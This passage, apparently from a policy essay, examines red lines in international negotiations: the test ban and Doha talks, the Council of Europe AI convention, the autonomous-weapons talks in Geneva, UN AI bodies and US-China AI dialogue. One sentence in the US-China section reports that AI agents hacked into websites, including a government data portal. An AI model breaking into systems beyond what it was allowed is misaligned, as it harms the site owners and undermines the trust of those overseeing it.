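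But the ministers never reached the 20th topic, cotton. West African producers were pressing the United States to cut subsidies to its own growers deeply, and some critics suspected, without proof, that it preferred the talks to fail over the safeguard rather than over cotton. The American government did have reason to worry about ratification, since the president's authority to obtain a yes-or-no vote in Congress had expired in 2007. Congress had also just passed a generous farm law over President George W. Bush's veto.

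India also had political reasons to hold firm, with an election due in 2009. Its tariff ceilings on most farm products were far above the duties it actually charged, so it could raise those duties considerably without using the disputed part of the safeguard. Its position therefore looks partly symbolic, although some products had much lower ceilings and other G33 members had less room to raise duties.

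The chair's draft of December 2008 offered a compromise between the two triggers. Lamy still decided not to call ministers back, because they remained divided over the safeguard, cotton, and special tariff cuts for whole industries. By April 2011 he was calling the gap on industrial tariffs unbridgeable for the time being.

If the safeguard had been the only serious obstacle, a compromise on the trigger should have brought the round close to completion. The later record suggests the safeguard was one of several. But the financial crisis deepened that autumn and a new American administration took office in January 2009, so governments may have refused terms they would have accepted in July.

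### Telling a true incompatibility from an apparent one

Governments usually keep something back, so the gap between their public positions is a poor guide to the gap between their red lines. In early 1963 the Americans publicly asked for seven inspections and the Soviets offered three, but the Americans would have settled for five. Historians know this from American documents declassified later. The evidence about Soviet limits is weaker because it comes mostly from Khrushchev's memoirs and what he told foreign visitors. For Doha, there are public texts and participants' accounts but no comparable set of internal records.

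Negotiators can learn more during the talks by changing a proposal's design as well as its numbers. Wiesner's plan would have tested whether Khrushchev objected to four visits anywhere or only to visits near military sites. If a government rejects several designs that meet its stated concern, it probably has another concern or does not want the agreement. Khrushchev's refusal in Moscow to discuss safeguards against spying suggested that one of these was true of the Soviet government.

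The parties can also check the facts behind a demand. Some of the gap in 1960 came from bad data, because the American figure of 20 was based partly on a mistaken count of earthquakes. Correcting the count lowered the demand enough to make compromise conceivable, though it did not produce an agreement. A joint study might have found the error sooner. Soviet and Western scientists met in late 1959 but could not agree on the evidence, and the shooting down of an American spy plane in May 1960 ended plans for joint research.

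Another useful test is to take the disputed subject out of the talks and see whether the parties can agree on everything else. When the nuclear powers set aside underground tests, they settled the rest in days, which suggests that inspections had been the obstacle. WTO members never tried this with the safeguard in 2008. In 2013 they agreed on simpler customs procedures, but they still could not agree on the larger exchange of farm and industrial trade concessions. The safeguard's trigger was probably negotiable, but the whole package may not have been acceptable to all the main governments.

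### What followed, and what it cost

The nuclear powers narrowed the test ban treaty to exclude underground tests. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and with it most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but it left them free to keep developing weapons. MacDonald (2013) notes in *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* that hundreds of underground tests followed over the next decades.

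Kennedy's administration promised to continue an active underground nuclear testing programme and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests to win the support of the American military chiefs. That readiness cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993. Governments completed a comprehensive test ban treaty only in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

They also went ahead with fewer parties than Moscow had wanted. France and China never signed, and Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific and 23 Chinese ones through 1980. Waiting for France would probably have meant no treaty at all, so these tests were not simply a result of going ahead without France.

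Suspending talks preserves the chance of a later deal, but governments can do harm in the meantime. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 nuclear weapons in 1961 and 1962, as their moratorium broke down and the Geneva conference stalled. The Doha Round had already been suspended once, in 2006, before ministers returned to many of the same disputes.

When the talks collapsed in 2008, the WTO's members lost the tariff savings in Lamy's package, though his estimate assumed that they would finish, ratify and carry out the agreement. A provisional settlement of a long dispute over the EU's banana tariffs also lapsed, and the governments involved did not reach another until December 2009. West African cotton growers got no agreement on American subsidies.

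Members later completed smaller agreements, including a ban on farm export subsidies in 2015. That year they could not agree whether to continue the Doha Round, but they promised to keep negotiating on the safeguard.

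## How states have negotiated multilateral texts on AI

Three sets of multilateral talks on AI have revealed some of the participants' red lines. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated a treaty on AI between 2022 and 2024. The parties to a UN weapons convention have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance.

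### The Council of Europe's convention

In 2021 the Council of Europe's ministers asked a new committee to draft a legal instrument on AI that would be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and be "conducive to innovation". The committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, according to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report to the organisation's parliamentary assembly. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries took part, but China did not.

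According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a preparatory study had given three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to bind themselves to general principles. The committee had still not decided whether to choose that form in January 2023, when its first published draft had the word "Framework" in square brackets.

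The Council of Europe's committee published four drafts. The chair prepared the first two, the *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) and the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The third, the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed rival options, and the fourth, the *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), contained the compromise.

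| Draft | Private companies | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The treaty applies to public and private bodies alike | It does not apply to defence, but has no general exemption for national security |
| July 2023 | It makes no distinction between public and private | States may restrict its principles only on grounds that their laws and other treaties already allow, including security and defence |
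| December 2023 | Three options, from equal treatment to weaker duties for the private sector | Four options on national security, and a proposal to leave out defence |
| March 2024 | Each party must address the risks, but chooses how | No party has to apply the treaty to national security activities, and it does not cover defence |

From the start, the American delegation had wanted to exclude private companies from the treaty, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, according to *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a Euractiv report from June 2023. At American request, the committee also moved the drafting into closed meetings that only potential signatories could attend, because governments did not want their positions known. That June the United States proposed an "opt-in", under which the treaty would apply to public bodies and each government could extend it to companies. The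 chair's July draft omitted the opt-in, but by December the disagreement was visible in the text.

Talks stalled at the plenary in January 2024. The law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The EU offered an "opt-out" instead. The United States could have exempted its companies under either an opt-out or an opt-in, so the two sides were arguing about what would happen if a government did nothing. With an opt-out, the treaty would cover a country's companies until its government publicly excluded them, while an opt-in would let the government leave them out without an announcement.

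The Europeans had reason to give way because they wanted the support of the country with the leading AI companies, but they feared that an American exemption would fundamentally weaken the treaty, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024). Under the March compromise, every party "shall address" the risks from private companies. Each must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's own principles and obligations or by "other appropriate measures". Neither option is the default, and a party can change its declaration at any time. The EU could therefore say that the treaty covers the private sector, while the United States could still decide how to address the risks from American companies.

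Ævarsdóttir complains that the drafting group settled the treaty's scope too late for meaningful debate in the plenary, and the draft opinion in the same report calls the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Campaigners had made a related objection in a letter to the American secretary of state, arguing that if the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should take an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. The EU's opt-out would have worked roughly this way. It would have bound American companies no more than the compromise does, but it would have made it harder for other governments to choose the weaker route.

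### Small changes of wording on security

The changes to the national security exemption were subtler. One of the December options exempted activities that protect "essential" national security interests "if" those activities respect international law. The March text dropped "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that", which turned compliance with international law from a condition into an assumption. The parliamentary assembly's committee proposed returning to a narrower rule, under which a state could restrict the treaty only where necessary for security or defence, but ministers kept the exemption in the text they adopted in May 2024.

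The drafters weakened the treaty's nearest equivalent to AI red lines in a similar way. The July 2023 draft would have required each party to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. The March 2024 text only requires a party to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters also dropped the first draft's right to have a human review certain automated decisions.

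An exemption for research may matter more for advanced AI than any of these. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very capable model largely outside the treaty, at least until it began testing or releasing the model. The treaty also contains no obligation aimed at general-purpose models, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out.

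Stoyanova concludes from the published documents that the drafters lowered the level of protection as they went along, although she thinks abstract obligations are not necessarily weak. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), which summarises a study by Wade Hoxtell, finds that the exemptions will probably make the treaty less effective but that the compromises also made it easier for states around the world to join. The public record does not show how firm the American limit was, because the delegations bargained in private and nobody tested the threat not to sign.

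### Signatures without ratifications

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By late October, only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

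Three parties or signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them in full, Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and the EU will rely on its existing AI Act. The United States made no declaration when it signed and does not need to make one until it ratifies.

Governments may be slow to ratify for ordinary reasons, such as parliamentary timetables and the need to check their own laws. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) adds that they also have a political reason to wait, because a government that has only signed already gets credit for supporting the treaty without the scrutiny that its parties will face. Once the convention is in force, those parties will start to meet, interpret the text and develop common expectations of one another. The article uses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's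 term "expressive hard law" for a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal.

The Europeans' concessions to secure American participation have so far produced only a signature, from President Biden's administration. An American official defended the treaty at the time as one that "still allows companies to innovate", according to Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*. President Trump has rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so ratification looks unlikely for now.

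### Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so states can adopt a new protocol on autonomous weapons only if none of the 128 parties objects. One government can therefore block a proposal without winning a vote or offering an alternative.

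The parties have changed the experts' mandate only gradually. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports the first mandate, and UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, reports the second.

| Year | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| 2013 | A meeting to "discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2023 | "A set of elements of an instrument", formulated by consensus and without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be |
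| 2026 | An instrument, developed within two years, and a recommendation on whether it should be binding |

Under the 2023 mandate, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a chair's text that he revised between sessions. According to the *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, in early 2026 he planned to skip the general debate, take comments on each box of the text, and then direct delegations to the points where they disagreed. He also urged them not to raise new ideas.

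Delegations first had to decide which weapons they were talking about. A common description is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This excludes a drone whose pilot chooses each target from a distance but includes some weapons that use no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. In a 2022 paper, China gave a narrower definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. It listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn and expand its capabilities beyond what humans expect. If a ban covered only weapons with all five features, few armed forces would have to give up anything they want.

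A second dispute is about the human role. Many states and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control". The United States has long preferred the term human "judgement", because a commander can exercise judgement in deciding to deploy a weapon even without controlling each strike. The rolling text combined the two in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". As with the outlines discussed earlier, each side can read its own position into this phrase. In early 2026 one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow such control, and others objected that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft.

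The hardest dispute is over whether rules on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose committing to binding rules. India has argued in the past that a binding treaty would be premature. In November 2023, India and Russia voted in committee against the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons, while China abstained. China has said that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that it is hard to tell how much it would concede.

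### How the Review Conference ended

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year of the mandate. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number rose to more than 70 at the March 2026 session after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of all parties to the convention.

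On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The report gave all 128 parties a set of elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether that instrument would be legally binding. This probably made the elements easier to accept, so the consensus is weak evidence that the same governments would accept them in a treaty.

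The Review Conference, held about every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November to decide the next steps. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported that Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which both sides use increasingly autonomous drones, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

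Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. The delegations finally agreed after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

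Opponents of a treaty refused a mandate that would commit them to binding rules in advance, which suggests that this was a red line. They accepted one that moves from "elements" to an instrument. They can still refuse binding status in 2028, so they gave up little by accepting the mandate. But it may make a later refusal more awkward, because the experts must now make a recommendation on this point, which every earlier mandate avoided.

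The size of the majority for a treaty can vary greatly with what states are asked to support. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. About 100 wanted binding rules, and 66 CCW parties had said they were ready to negotiate from a particular text. These counts come from different dates and forums, but they suggest that support can shrink as a proposal becomes more specific.

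A group of willing states could write its own treaty outside the CCW. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, some observers and former military officers want governments to be prepared for this. Governments wrote such treaties on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both contain real prohibitions, but the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither. The states with the most advanced arsenals would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

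### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly's talks on AI governance had a more modest aim. In September 2024 a UN advisory body made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and an exchange for technical standards. It considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and verify, but did not recommend creating one yet. That month governments committed to creating the panel and the dialogue in the non-binding Global Digital Compact. The Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote.

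The resolution has few terms that a powerful state would need to resist. It confines both bodies to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research in reports that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe a policy's effects but not tell governments to adopt it. The panel has no power to demand information from companies or governments. The dialogue is a place "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, and has no mandate to negotiate rules. The first mandate on autonomous weapons was also to discuss, and the parties agreed to develop an instrument thirteen years later.

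The Trump administration opposed even this, and the United States voted against the panel's members when the UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. Unlike the CCW, the Assembly can decide by majority, so the American vote did not stop the appointments. But its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, so a majority cannot make the United States take the panel's advice.

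El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the United Nations (2026) had announced. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* listed the panel's annual report on the programme for the first morning. António Guterres told the meeting that an experiment on human societies was under way "without a plan, and without consent" (quoted in UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, 2026).

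More than 3,000 people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The main product was the co-chairs' own summary, which describes four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the first two. One is that AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging implications. The other is that unequal access to infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affects which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.

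No government has to give up anything to agree with either statement. Delegations also don't have to accept the wording of a co-chairs' summary, as they would with a negotiated text, so they have less reason to reveal what they would refuse. The dialogue is therefore a poor way to find red lines, though it may serve other purposes. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see it as a rare opportunity when international cooperation is shrinking. Countries with little computing power can also use it to raise demands that the Council of Europe, with its narrower membership, largely left aside.

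### Limits that recur

Governments protected their military and security activities in all three negotiations. The Council of Europe left defence out of its treaty and exempted national security, and the General Assembly restricted its panel and dialogue to civilian AI. In the CCW, where governments do discuss weapons, the military powers have not committed to binding rules. If campaigners seek one treaty for both civilian and military AI, governments will probably raise this limit early. The American and Chinese presidents addressed military AI outside these negotiations, in a statement in November 2026.

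The leading AI states have also kept control over how the rules would apply at home. In the Council of Europe, the United States fought over who would decide which rules applied to American companies. At the CCW, opponents of a treaty postponed the choice of legal form until the end. None of the three texts provides for inspectors. Parties to the Council of Europe's convention will report on themselves and set up their own oversight bodies, and the UN panel depends on information that others choose to share.

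None of the texts has yet required a leading AI state to give up anything of value. The United States has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's convention, so it is not bound by it. If it ratified, it could choose its own measures for companies. The EU accepted the fullest obligations, but it is meeting them through a law it had already passed for its own reasons. China is outside the convention, and neither the CCW nor the General Assembly has asked it for a binding concession on AI.

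This could change if the parties to the CCW agree on a strict protocol in 2028, or if the Council of Europe's convention enters into force and its members gradually interpret it more strictly. But the ozone rules became stricter because the main producing countries came to want controls, whereas the United States has moved away from supporting controls on AI since it signed the convention in 2024.

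Delegations in these talks argued about human rights, weapons and access to technology. No text they negotiated would have required a government to cap the computing power used to train a model, halt a dangerous training run or admit foreign inspectors to a data centre. The leading states may well refuse such terms, but these talks do not show whether they would.

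## The talks between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly since 2023. They have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has publicly proposed terms for a treaty, so the talks are still in what Touval calls pre-negotiation.

### The first attempt

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, these were the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, and Xi appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel. The presidents told their officials to continue the talks, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024.

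Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The two governments' public summaries had little in common. In theirs, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

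That November, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording would still allow software to analyse warning data or suggest options, provided that a person decides, so it is narrower than the ban on AI in nuclear command and control that people sometimes describe. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, nonetheless valued the agreement as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it uninterested.

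### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Contacts resumed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers could exploit it. Officials from both countries quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep such models away from non-state actors. A few days later China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

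Chinese officials remained guarded through the summer. Asked on 7 September about reports of an imminent meeting, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in communication, as Shao and Feng (2026) reported for Xinhua. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed AI, tariffs and critical minerals. UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」*, a Taiwanese report, describes an American proposal for a notification system that would include national security incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the AI discussion had not covered export controls.

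China's commerce ministry called the 2026 talks the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The 2024 meeting in Geneva was a separate meeting about AI, and China used it to complain about chips. The 2026 talks were part of a trade negotiation, where China had other opportunities to raise that complaint.

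Xi was in Washington for a state visit later that week. On 26 September both governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the next round will be in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House described much the same outcome, but added that the presidents had agreed to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Chinese statements have continued to use "AI" except when reporting Trump's own words.

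### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the AI contacts as technical-level conversations and "still a work in progress", according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent was more hopeful about the next meeting. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

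Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. No written statement released after the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

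The official Chinese account does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This appears among Xi's own remarks, not the points the two presidents agreed on, which concern an action plan for relations in general. According to the same account, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

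Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC in an interview that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits but had not discussed how to define them, according to HK01's *APEC｜特朗普*.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objections to American restrictions on China |
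| Peru, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol", particularly to keep models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel, using the term "super intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel, using the term "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomy in "major" military actions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

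The American and Chinese accounts matched most closely for the talks in Peru and Washington, where both governments put the same outcome in writing. In May and November 2026, the more specific American version came from Bessent on television. He may have described accurately what the presidents said to each other, but China has not publicly accepted the military rule, so it could easily deny later that it had agreed to it. Denying the nuclear understanding of 2024 would be much harder.

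### The round reported for 27 November

UDN reported in November that the two governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for the 27th and that preparations were under way through the trade mechanism. It gave no source for the date. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) had expected the dialogue to take place in the days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

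By 5 December there was no public sign that the round had taken place, been postponed or produced anything. This is a little surprising, because China usually publicises such meetings quickly. A new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry described its talks the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The ministry had also confirmed September's AI dialogue within four days.

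The date may have been wrong, since 27 November was the day after American Thanksgiving. Officials may also have postponed the round, met quietly, or counted their discussions in Shenzhen as the November dialogue. The lack of news is therefore only weak evidence that the talks are in trouble.

### What the understandings leave undefined

Neither government has published a definition of an AI incident. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a hack that used AI or a market crash. A channel between the two governments would be most clearly useful when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, does something its developer did not intend. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, Washington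 would need to persuade Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack.

Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel for these warnings or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A finance ministry could pass on a message about a market crash, but a warning about an intrusion into a military network would need to go to someone who can reach the commanders at once. The two governments are negotiating a separate memorandum on military crisis communications, and have not explained how the two arrangements would work together. By comparison, the 1963 agreement that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route, the backup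 radio link and the teletype machines.

A definition would matter even if both governments wanted the channel to work. A government that sends a warning admits that one of its models has gone wrong and may reveal what the model can do. If each side sets the threshold for itself, officials can tell themselves that an embarrassing case falls below it. If the threshold is too low, the channel may carry so many routine reports that nobody treats an alert as urgent.

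The military understanding is even vaguer. Bessent's first phrase covers "any" military decision, but the second forbids autonomy only in "major" actions. If the second is the actual rule, smaller strikes could be fully autonomous, and neither government has explained which actions count as major. What counts as human involvement is also unclear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer would still be involved, but might approve whatever the system proposed.

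The two governments have also not announced any way to check compliance. From the outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software chose alone, and the records that could show which it was would be in secret military systems.

### The limits each side has signalled

American officials want to keep their country's lead in AI. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Support for talks has clearly grown since then, but that does not mean the United States would give up its lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the talks are possible because Trump is confident in that lead, and considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable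 future".

Chip controls are the most visible part of this policy. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule could have a large effect. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that one American think tank had forecast that China would rent almost a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres by the end of 2027.

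The controls themselves can still change, however. Washington has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. A week after the new rule, Trump helped restore Jensen Huang, an opponent of strict controls, as head of Nvidia. Greer's remark in September suggests a narrower limit, that American negotiators will not discuss export controls in the AI talks. It is too early to tell how firm that limit is.

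Another objection, raised by David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, is that the United States could not verify whether China was complying. This could be a real obstacle or a convenient reason to avoid a deal, as the lack of inspections could have been in the 1950s. The objection is stronger against limits on training, which a country could break in secret, than against an incident channel, which either side can test by sending a message. Trump has also ruled out any "globalist" regulation of AI. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, but its foreign ministry said in September that it was also willing to continue the talks with Washington.

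China's main stated concern is containment. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators suggested Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, and predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further. The November rule will have strengthened that view. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures.

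Chinese officials have also presented their country as less interested than the United States in building AI that matches humans at every task. If that is true, they can ask why China should accept limits because of a danger that American companies are creating. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is less interested, noting that leaders of its top AI laboratories complain openly about their lack of computing power. Both accounts could be partly right, since a country without enough computing power to compete at the frontier has reason to invest elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times adds that Beijing could use its weaker position to win concessions, as Washington believes China did when it joined the WTO.

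The two governments' positions conflict most directly over limits on computing power. If American developers had 10 units of it and Chinese developers had 4, a treaty that froze both at their present level would preserve the American lead, and China would probably refuse it. A common ceiling of 10 units, like the equal ceilings agreed at Vladivostok, would let China catch up while the United States could add nothing, and Washington would probably refuse that. Taken literally, an American red line against losing the lead and a Chinese one against making it permanent rule out a lasting cap. The governments might relax these red lines if both came to fear their own systems more than each other's.

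Other rules would leave the balance between the two countries largely unchanged. Neither has to fall behind to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, warn the other about incidents or keep dangerous models away from terrorists. These are the subjects on which the two governments have made progress so far.

### Whether to link AI safety to trade

Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP that leaving the export of advanced chips to separate meetings could improve the atmosphere of the AI talks, TAG24 reported. The talks in Geneva support his suggestion, because the argument over chips there displaced the discussion of safety. An incident channel also benefits both countries whatever happens to tariffs, so neither should need a concession in return for agreeing to it. Offering concessions would encourage both to exaggerate their reluctance.

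Separate talks on AI might also survive a dispute over another issue, but in July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI channel that either side can suspend during a dispute would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

The case for linking AI to other issues is that an agreement needs trades across them. If the United States wants China to accept limits on powerful models, it has to offer something in return, and access to chips is the obvious candidate because it would reduce the disadvantage China fears. China also has leverage through critical minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

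How much China would concede in exchange for chips is less certain. MacCarthy, who favours looser controls, argues that Beijing does not want to depend on American chips that Washington could cut off, and would rather endure a gap while Chinese suppliers such as Huawei catch up. If so, an offer of chips may win few concessions on safety. However, China's protest over the data-centre rule suggests that it values foreign computing power, at least for now. An offer would also be more persuasive if Beijing trusted Washington to keep supplying the chips after China had accepted the limits.

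In practice, trade and AI are already partly linked. Bessent and He lead both sets of talks, and the trade truce has been hard to extend. The United States reportedly proposed another six months in September, China wanted it to last until the end of Trump's term, and they settled on two months. China protested the November chip rule but kept its ban on exporting gallium and two other minerals to the United States on hold until 27 January.

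The best arrangement probably depends on what the governments want to agree on. They could set up the incident channel separately, with its own staff and a promise to keep it open during disputes. A cap on computing power would be much harder to separate from chip controls, because the controls help determine how far behind China would be when the cap took effect. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January, according to Sky News Arabia. If the truce lapses, it will be the first real test of whether the AI dialogue can outlast a trade dispute.

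## Does a treaty on advanced AI need a detailed draft before talks begin?

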